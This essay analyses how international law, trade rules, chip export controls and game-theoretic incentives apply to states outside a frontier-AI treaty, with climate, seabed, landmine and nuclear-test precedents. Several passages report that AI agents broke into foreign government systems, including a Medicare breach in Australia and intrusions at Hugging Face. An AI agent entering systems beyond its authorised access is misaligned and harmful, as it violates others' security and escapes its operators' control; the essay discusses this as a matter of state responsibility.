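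Few government statements on frontier AI would meet these conditions. The Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Call are political commitments, and most of their promises are too general to be legally binding. An American president could go further and announce that no company may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a federal agency has tested it, and that the United States considers itself legally bound by this promise. Other states would then have a legal claim without any treaty. The president would still need power under American law to enforce the promise, and Congress might not cooperate.

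### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi Jinping may have made an oral agreement on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

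The two leaders' own reported words are vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026) and later told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

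A commitment can bind a state even if it was made orally. The Vienna Convention applies only to written treaties, but it does not affect the legal force of oral agreements. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to its foreign minister's oral assurance to a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. The minister had written down what he said, however, so the judges knew exactly what he had promised.

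Nobody outside the Shenzhen meeting can be certain what was agreed. Bessent gave two versions in one interview. One would ban AI from making "any military decisions" without a human, which would cover even the choice of a supply route. The other, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, covers far less and might allow AI to choose the targets once the operation had begun. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

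The understanding is no stronger if read as two separate promises. Bessent, unlike a president or foreign minister, has no automatic authority to bind the country, and he was describing a conversation, not making a commitment. Trump has that authority, but "joint guardrails" has no specific content. In 1986 the ICJ declined to treat a remark by Mali's president about the border with Burkina Faso as binding, partly because the two countries could have made a formal agreement, as Washington and Beijing could now.

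The Shenzhen understanding is therefore most likely a political commitment. It is also less well documented than Joe Biden and Xi's commitment in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. American law requires the government to put binding oral agreements with other countries in writing and report them to Congress. If the administration reported the Shenzhen understanding under that law, that would be good evidence that it considers the understanding legally binding.

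### Custom and persistent objectors

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open the possibility that a treaty's rules can also bind non-parties by becoming customary law. The standard is high. In a 1969 case, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to follow a treaty's method for dividing the North Sea seabed, although it had signed the treaty without ratifying it. The ICJ disagreed because it required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states especially affected by the rule, and evidence that states followed the rule because they thought the law required it.

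A frontier-AI treaty would especially affect states such as the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. If both rejected the treaty, its specific limits could hardly become customary international law, even if many other countries joined.

Even when a customary rule forms, a state that has openly and consistently objected from the start can remain exempt, but an objection first made after the rule has formed comes too late. In 1951, the ICJ found that a supposed ten-mile limit on enclosing bays could not apply to Norway because Norway had always opposed it.

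The American government has repeatedly objected to international control of AI, but that objection would not exempt the United States from a duty to prevent companies at home from harming people abroad. It would be exempt only if it claimed a right to allow such harm, which would be awkward for a country that won compensation from Canada when fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal's 1941 award in that case, Trail Smelter, is the usual starting point for the modern law on cross-border harm.

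### Due diligence and the 2025 climate opinion

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 applied a similar idea outside environmental law. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. Although nobody proved that Albania had laid them, the ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The Court declared that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against other states' rights.

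Due diligence is the reasonable care that a state must take to meet duties of this kind. It is a standard of conduct attached to another obligation, not a separate obligation (Verfassungsblog). A state that took reasonable care has not broken the law just because harm occurred. The care required depends on factors including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and how likely and severe the harm is (Besson, 2023, *Due diligence in international law*).

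The ICJ gave its fullest account of this standard in an advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of the law that binds them. Brunnée notes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that the judges were unanimous on all the formal conclusions. They found that customary international law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the United States therefore keeps these duties even after leaving the Paris Agreement.

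According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), a careful state regulates private companies as well as public bodies, monitors them and enforces its rules. It also seeks scientific evidence, assesses the risks of major projects and, where necessary, notifies and consults other states. Recommended standards can help define what is reasonable even when they aren't binding, and richer and more capable states must do more. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the danger is well established and threatens every state.

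The Court also said that states do not have to conclude treaties, but must try in good faith to reach suitable forms of collective action. Nor may they present their efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". A government that offers its national rules in place of international ones, and asks others to take them on trust, would have difficulty reconciling that position with the Court's statement.

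Under paragraph 315 of the opinion, a non-party may "in certain instances" count as fulfilling its customary duties if its cooperation with the members of the three main climate treaties is "equivalent to that of a State party". A non-party that doesn't cooperate in this way has the "full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices conform to those duties.

The Court referred to equivalent cooperation, not equivalent legislation, so national rules alone may not be enough. It also did not explain in which instances such cooperation would suffice. A country that cut its emissions as fast as the treaty members but withheld its data and avoided negotiations would not clearly qualify. It would not automatically be in breach and could still try to prove that its conduct meets the customary standard, but it couldn't expect other states to assume so.

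Treaty members aren't fully protected from claims under customary law either. The ICJ held that full compliance with the climate treaties "suggests" that a state substantially meets its customary duties, and four judges added that it doesn't automatically prove this. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) finds that the opinion leaves the content of the duty unclear. He thinks a court could look for signs that a state is taking care, such as a long-term strategy, targets, and policies that match them. Repeated failures would create a presumption of breach, which the state could rebut. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2024, when it ruled against Switzerland because of "critical lacunae" in its climate policy.

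### From climate change to AI

A lawyer who wanted to apply the climate opinion to a non-party with its own AI laws would need five premises:

1. The customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states extends beyond the environment.
2. Frontier AI poses a risk of such harm.
3. States have a recognisable standard of care for frontier AI.
4. A widely adopted AI treaty would help define that standard for everyone, as the climate treaties do.
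5. A non-party that cooperated as members do could therefore count as meeting its duty, and one that did not would have to prove that it conformed.

It is uncertain whether the duty extends to AI. Corfu Channel supports extending it, since that case concerned sea mines rather than environmental harm, but the ICJ built its climate reasoning mainly on environmental cases. Governments disagree about cyberspace, the nearest comparison for AI agents. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept that states have a binding duty of due diligence there, while Britain and Israel have said that state practice has not yet established such a rule. The UN norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for cyberattacks is voluntary. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* claims only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to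 be developed on their territory, which seems about right.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is and that lawyers still debate what the principle requires.

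The climate opinion, published a few months after their article, only partly supports their argument. The ICJ used precaution to help determine how much care an existing duty requires, not to create a new duty. Relying on the right to life also raises a problem when the people at risk are abroad. The United States is a party to the main treaty on civil and political rights but has long denied that the treaty protects people outside its territory. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

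Evidence of risk is stronger for some AI harms than for others. AI agents have already broken into computer systems abroad. Governments have no evidence on mass deaths or extinction comparable to the decades of climate reports on which the ICJ relied, though the UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI may eventually provide some. The Court held that a state may not ignore plausible signs of danger while it waits for proof. Uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk therefore affects how much care a state must take more than whether it must take any.

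**The missing standard of care** is at least as serious a gap. McIntyre writes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the standard can be uncertain in practice even for shared rivers, where the duty to prevent harm is long established. For frontier AI, the EU and California set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. No binding national law requires outside testing for catastrophic risks before release, so a court would have little basis for finding that customary international law does.

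The EU, South Korea and California all require frontier developers to deal with serious risks, and the September Call and the Paris Call add international support for evaluation and incident sharing. Using Mayer's approach, a court might conclude that a technologically advanced state with no rules for developers, no monitoring and no way to warn others was not taking reasonable care. But the court could not derive a compute threshold from customary law. Judge Georg Nolte rejected the idea that custom alone could produce fixed emission targets even for climate change.

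The AI treaty assumed here is still hypothetical. Nearly every state has joined the UN climate convention, so its members' conduct is good evidence of what states in general accept. The conduct of an AI treaty's members would be much weaker evidence if there were only twenty of them.

If such a treaty were widely adopted, the reasoning applied to climate would favor non-parties that took part in the common work. A non-party that shared its incident reports and test results with members would have a better case than one that had stricter laws but shared nothing.

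### When a company's agent breaks into a foreign government system

The uncertainty matters in cases such as OpenAI's Medicare breach in Australia. Australia could not hold the United States responsible for the break-in itself. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its own officials and for private actors whom it instructs, directs or controls. It does not answer for a company's acts merely because the company is on its territory. If the US military had been running the agent, the break-in would probably count as an American act even if the agent had exceeded its instructions, because a state also answers for officials who exceed their instructions.

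Australia would have to argue instead that the United States failed to take reasonable care. That would depend largely on what American officials knew or should have known. In June 2026 they apparently knew nothing of the breach, and the summer's other break-ins had not yet come to light. A similar breach in 2027 would be much easier to foresee. Just Security notes that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and that agents may act unpredictably. But a government can foresee that poorly supervised agents will attack something, even if it cannot predict which system. The United States also has the money and expertise to supervise them, so it would have to explain why it still relied on voluntary controls.

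The harm might not have been serious enough, since the agent apparently saw no patient records. Australia could reply that entering a government system without permission violates its sovereignty even if nothing breaks, but states disagree about that too. Australia would have a much stronger claim if an agent stopped Medicare from paying hospitals. The same would be true if it could prove that American officials had learned of an intrusion and not warned it, since Albania lost the Corfu Channel case for failing to give a warning.

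Even with a good claim, Australia would struggle to find a court to hear it. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia could respond by suspending an obligation it owed the United States, but if it were wrong about the breach, it would itself have broken international law. Taking the company to court under Australian law would avoid the question of American responsibility.

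A treaty could make a state liable for harm whether or not it was careless. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million to settle the claim. Customary international law places no comparable liability on states for AI. A state outside an AI treaty could accept such liability through a binding public declaration, like the one France made to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests. It would then have a financial reason to make its own rules work.

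## What non-members lose in trade, chips and influence

A state outside an AI treaty would owe the members little under customary law, so the members' strongest response would probably be economic. They could keep its AI products out of their markets, refuse to sell it chips, and write standards that affect its companies without giving it a vote. This would hurt a country that pays to use foreign models and imports all its chips far more than it would hurt the United States, which sells both.

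### Market access and WTO law

Treaty members could restrict online access to a non-member's models and imports of goods that contain its AI, such as cars or robots. Under the certification proposal, they could also refuse anything a company had made with that AI's help. Online access is a service, covered by the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), while goods are covered by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Both generally forbid a WTO member from treating one member's trade worse than another's, so a ban on one country's AI would need a legal exception. Lawyers still debate whether these agreements apply to AI. Trager and colleagues assume they do, because WTO judges have applied older rules to new technologies before.

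Under the general exceptions in WTO rules, a government may restrict trade when necessary to protect human life or health, as long as it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. To judge necessity, WTO tribunals consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. In the legal appendix to their proposal, Trager and colleagues conclude that trade controls on AI would probably be allowed if they followed agreed international standards and actually reduced the risks.

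Their argument works best against a non-member with weak rules. A non-member with strict rules could argue that members can examine its laws instead of banning its models, and admit the models if the laws are good enough. The American turtle rules failed in 1998 partly because officials had not considered other countries' programmes.

Treaty members would also have to apply the same standard at home. Antigua challenged American laws that stopped foreign companies from offering online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated domestic companies taking online bets on horse races in the same way. A country that barred a foreign model because it lacked an outside safety test would have to demand that test from its own developers, and no national law yet requires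 one.

The security exceptions look broader. They let a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed cases, such as trade in military supplies or a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government is the sole judge of whether the exception applies.

A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019, in Russia-Transit. Ukraine had complained that Russia restricted road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and described one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It let Russia define its security interests in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them.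 Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine counted as an emergency.

In December 2022 other panels applied a similar test to Donald Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs. They ruled against the United States because they found no emergency serious enough to justify the tariffs.

A treaty's members would struggle to show that a peaceful country with its own AI laws had caused an emergency just by not joining. They would have a better case against a military rival, or after a major AI attack. A Security Council decision would give them a separate legal defence, because WTO agreements also exempt measures that carry out UN Charter duties to keep the peace, but the United States and China could each veto such a decision. WTO law therefore gives a non-member some protection from a ban based only on its refusal to join, and much less from a ban on models that fail a safety standard. Even a non-member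 that won its case might gain nothing, because the loser can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the appeal.

### Would trade penalties make states join?

The best-known model of trade penalties comes from climate economics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, begins with free-riding. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions, but most of the benefit goes to others. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to

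its share of world output x the worldwide damage from one ton of CO2.

If ten countries are the same size, each sets a price at 10 per cent of the efficient level. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average is about 12 per cent. Voluntary coalitions add little, because each new member raises the price the others must pay and makes leaving more tempting. In the ten-country example, only coalitions of two are stable, and the average price reaches 20 per cent of the efficient level.

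Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, which they may reach with a tax, a trading scheme or both. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. A government deciding whether to join therefore compares the cost of the carbon price with the cost of the tariff. One that already prices carbon at $25 a ton gives up almost nothing by joining.

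Nordhaus tested tariffs of up to 10 per cent in a larger model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. A relatively low tariff was enough for high participation at target carbon prices of up to $50 a ton, but at $100 even the highest tariff could not sustain a large coalition. A small penalty can therefore support a moderate obligation but not a very costly one.

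Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI:

- Each ton of CO2 does about the same damage wherever a country emits it, so a club that covers 80 per cent of emissions does most of the good. If one uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, a club that covered 80 per cent of frontier developers might leave most of the danger in place.
- A carbon price is one number that anyone can compare. AI safety has no such number, and compute thresholds go out of date.
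- Members of a working club must be able to penalise outsiders cheaply. A small tariff on clothes costs the importing country little, but a ban on the best AI models would deprive its companies of tools that competitors elsewhere would keep.
- Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law so that countries hit by the tariff could not retaliate. The United States could retaliate by withholding models and chips.
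- The countries in the model maximise their economic welfare and ignore ideology. A government that expects AI to decide the military balance would not join a treaty to avoid a 3 per cent tariff.

With a uniform tariff, customs officers would not have to trace which products involved AI, but the tariff would be harder to defend at the WTO because it would also apply to goods that pose no AI risk.

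Iverson (2024) added a second tier of countries to the climate model, which must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. A similar tier could suit states that accept some AI rules but not the whole treaty. In his results, however, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU, and an AI club without the United States would lack the larger of the two.

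### Chips

Denying a country chips hurts it more than a tariff does because most countries have no other supplier. The American government claims authority even over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including those that a foreign company has built into a server.

The latest American controls, which took effect on 19 November 2026, extend to computing power that customers rent, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. A data centre that starts serving such a customer must also get a licence, even if its chips were installed years ago.

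The limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the estimate behind the MIRI draft treaty, one H100 performs about 3.1 x 10^22 operations a year, so a Chinese company could still rent

750 x 3.1 x 10^22 = 2.3 x 10^25 operations a year

from one data centre, or one linked group of them, without triggering the rule. That is slightly more than GPT-4's estimated training run and less than a quarter of California's threshold.

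The rule may be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill that would have given it the authority to regulate such rentals.

About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. It exempts companies with American headquarters if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates now needs licences too, except for deals between approved companies.

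The rule affects these countries despite their friendly relations with the United States. Singapore and the UAE joined the United States and seven other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the day before the department released the rule. They signed as participants in Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. Israel also signed, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that don't already have American approval.

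Seven countries founded Pax Silica in December 2025. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and by August the group had 25 members (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call it a "club" whose insiders could control the bottlenecks in chip supply. The American government has denied wanting to isolate any country, but China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported.

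The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), promise to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and to set up working groups. They do not promise to test models or report AI accidents, and the declaration gives members no right to buy chips.

In the five newly listed countries, American officials will decide licences case by case. They will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the buyer's country controls its own exports, and how much it helps American enforcement. This resembles an equivalence test, but it covers smuggling rather than AI safety, so a country would gain nothing under these criteria by requiring independent testing of every frontier model. The department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions.

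If the United States refused to join a treaty, the members could not easily use control over chips against it. Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines they depend on would give them some power. But the most advanced of these machines use light sources built in San Diego, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. The Dutch government also has reasons to stay close to Washington. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported in November that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration.

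The United States could also hold back its models. In June the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A government that hopes to become a trusted partner is unlikely to vote for a chip embargo against the United States, which chooses the partners.

China has lacked legal access to the best American chips since October 2022, but its companies have kept releasing strong models. Chip controls can slow a large country with its own chip industry, but they could rule out frontier training altogether for a small country.

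### Rules made without a vote

The United States has long stayed outside a body whose rules affect its companies. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to manage mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Ronald Reagan refused to sign, mainly because of the mining rules. In 1994 other governments changed those rules to meet American objections and reserved a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the United States if it joined. The Senate has never voted on the convention.

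The Authority now has about 170 members, and American officials attend only as observers. The Council adopts mining rules by consensus, so the United States, had it joined, could have used its reserved seat to block any rule it disliked. American companies have sometimes had to go through other governments. Lockheed Martin, a defence company, obtained exploration rights from the Authority through a British subsidiary sponsored by Britain.

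On 24 April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law, including for areas that the International Seabed Authority claims to control. The Authority had issued exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may authorise such mining on its own.

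Trump's order shows that a powerful non-member can act without waiting for the members to agree, but can't make them accept the result. The convention forbids its parties to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its system, so a company with only an American permit could have trouble selling the metal or finding investors. An American AI developer licensed only by Washington could have similar trouble finding customers and investors in treaty countries.

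Even without a treaty, the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, wherever they train their models. It can also apply to a foreign company that keeps its AI system abroad if people in the EU use the output. The American government has no vote on these rules. American companies had more say because the Commission consulted them while experts drafted the code of practice. Meta then refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

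Researchers disagree about how far European rules change what companies do elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues describe both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that AI differs from data protection. European privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, and they then had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules might eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures already apply to the model and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so signatories will follow the code worldwide.

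Each is right about some of the measures:

| What the EU's rules ask for | Could a developer do it only for Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Hardly, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining two versions |
| Filters on questions and answers | Yes, according to where the user is |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No, if the same files serve every market |
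| Risk reports and incident reports | Yes; they go to the EU's AI Office |

People in Kenya or the United States may therefore use a safer model because of European law, while their governments never see the reports that explain its risks. A developer can also avoid the choice by not releasing a model in Europe. Meta did so in 2024, when it declined to license some image-capable Llama models to companies based in the EU.

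The United States is also trying to write its own standards through Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind it, presented the group as an alternative to UN efforts such as the Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). By ITIF's count, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI by August. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and wider access to computing power, according to the text reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Few other non-members could gather 35 governments around their own view of regulation.

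### What non-members gain

Governments also expect to gain from staying out. American officials most often mention freedom from other countries' caution. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, Vice-President JD Vance called for regulation that helps AI develop "rather than strangles it", according to Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025).

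The November chip rule shows how fast a government can move when it needs no one's agreement. It took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. It also scrapped the Biden administration's country tiers, which dated from January 2025 and which officials had never enforced. That speed makes it harder for partners to plan. Data centres already serving restricted companies got 90 days to obtain a licence, although their owners had planned for years of use. A non-member can tighten its safety rules just as fast after an accident, but other countries have to allow for the chance that it will loosen them.

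Secrecy is a more solid gain from staying out, because a new training method may be simple enough for one inspector to remember, and nobody can take it back once a rival has it. But a treaty need not require members to disclose everything. Trager and colleagues modeled their proposed confidentiality rules on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to use secret intelligence from governments and restricted which of its staff could see it. Trager and colleagues cite research that found these restrictions led governments to share more. Such rules would protect a state only to the extent that the agency's staff followed them.

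The third claimed gain, freedom from foreign inspectors, is worth most to a country that makes or controls its own chips. Countries that import chips may have to open their data centres anyway. Under the November rule, a supplier of American chips must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether companies from restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier can't simply go ahead with the sale. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia still ended up on the new list, but the disclosures could help its buyers get licences, because American officials will consider how well Malaysian controls work.

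## Whether other states can rely on restraint without a treaty

A government outside an AI treaty may still want its rivals to hold back, but laws that make its own country safer may not persuade them to. If Congress required developers to supervise their agents during testing, break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would become less likely whatever China did. A Chinese official deciding whether to slow down, however, would want to know whether the United States will stop before it builds a model that leaves China far behind. California's SB 53 doesn't provide that assurance, because a developer can publish its safety framework, report every incident and still train a larger model each year. Even a strict cap on training would reassure a rival only if the rival expected the cap to last.

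### A two-state example

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their frontier AI development or to race. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain. A state that restrains alone does worst, since it falls behind and still faces the dangers of its rival's models. Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other will restrain. If it restrains too, it can expect 4p. If it races, it can expect

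3p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + p.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means that p must be at least two thirds. A state that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and restraint only 2.4, even though the state would prefer both to hold back. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

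Each government also has to consider what the other believes. Chinese officials might trust an American cap but still expect Congress to repeal it because they suspect that Washington doesn't trust China.

### Repeal, weak enforcement and secrecy

A rival has at least three reasons to doubt a national cap on training. The legislature may repeal it, companies may ignore it, and the armed forces may have a secret project that exceeds it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the law will survive, a 90 per cent chance that companies will obey it, and an 80 per cent chance that there is no secret project. If these chances are independent, the probability of restraint is

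0.9 x 0.9 x 0.8 = 0.65,

which is just below two thirds. The rival would race although it thinks each part of the promise will probably hold.

Small improvements can change this result. For example, a state outside the treaty can still admit foreign inspectors. If they raised the last figure to 90 per cent, the product would be 0.73 and the rival would do better to show restraint.

Repeal is harder for a non-party to deal with. The MIRI draft treaty requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which would give the other side time to catch up. If this notice raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint would be worth 1 + 3p, and the required probability would fall from two thirds to one half. The rival in the example, which puts the probability at 65 per cent, would then restrain. A parliament can write a notice period into its own law, but it can usually repeal that too.

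### When racing alone pays best

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings a state 5 instead of 4 if the other state shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the other state races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both showed restraint. A promise without penalties no longer helps, because a state would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

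A penalty of 2 for racing alone would bring the payoff back to 3, as in the first example. If other states detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect on average.

If the states face the same choice repeatedly, one that was cheated can punish the cheat without a court or a treaty by racing from then on. The cheat gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, which may be enough to deter it. This works for tariffs because states can retaliate in later years. It would fail for AI if the first state to race successfully gained a lead that nobody could reverse.

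Whether 3 or 5 is closer to the truth depends on what governments expect from winning. Officials who think frontier AI will decide the military balance would choose 5 or more. The MIRI draft predicts that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, which would put the number far below 3. Good evidence of the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as a legal promise would.

### American landmine policy since 2014

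The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The United States never joined, but in 2014 the Obama administration adopted many of the treaty's limits as US policy, which has since changed four times.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama ends production of anti-personnel mines and their use outside the Korean Peninsula |
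| January 2020 | Donald Trump cancels these limits and allows mines that destroy themselves to be used anywhere |
| June 2022 | Joe Biden restores most of the limits and aims to join the treaty eventually |
| November 2024 | Biden approves anti-personnel mines for Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's limits on use |

In 2020 the White House justified its new landmine policy by saying that Obama's limits could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a war. Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* objected that the new policy isolated the United States and put civilians at risk. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reported that Biden sent mines to slow the Russian advance, although his own policy barred such transfers. He approved a second batch twelve days after the first, according to Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing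 Legacy on Landmines*. Biden's decision to send mines ended a pause on exports that dated from 1992.

The latest change came on 2 December 2025, when Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed a memo allowing regional commanders to approve the use of self-destructing mines without any fixed geographic limit. The memo took effect immediately, and the public learned of it only when the Washington Post obtained a copy and published a story, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until he signs one.

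Some limits survived, including those in the Amended Mines Protocol, a weaker treaty to which the United States is a party. The Protocol requires mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves and to be detectable. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, kept to the Protocol in its 2020 policy and again in the interim rules (Department of War, 2025). This supports the view that treaty rules last longer than a president's own.

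But Hegseth also kept two limits that go beyond the Protocol. American forces will not use any mines that stay dangerous indefinitely, and every mine they activate must destroy itself within 30 days. The military evidently finds these limits easy to accept, since the memo describes self-destructing mines as useful and less dangerous to civilians. How much a limit hampers the armed forces may therefore predict its survival about as well as its legal status does. American forces had also hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, so their conduct changed much less than the policy did.

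### The nuclear-test moratorium

American restraint on nuclear testing has lasted much longer. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium the next month. Bill Clinton extended the moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. It is still not in force, so the United States has at most a signatory's duty not to defeat its purpose.

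The moratorium has probably lasted because the United States would gain little by breaking it. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, while China has carried out about 45, and American laboratories now rely on simulations and experiments without a nuclear chain reaction. Losey (2025) reported in November that specialists agreed other countries would respond to full American tests with their own, which would give them a chance to catch up. A large underground explosion is also hard to hide from seismic instruments. In the terms of the two-state example, the payoff for testing alone is low and other states can tell whether the United States has tested.

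The restraint has nevertheless weakened since October 2025, when Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions and others thought it meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear which was intended.

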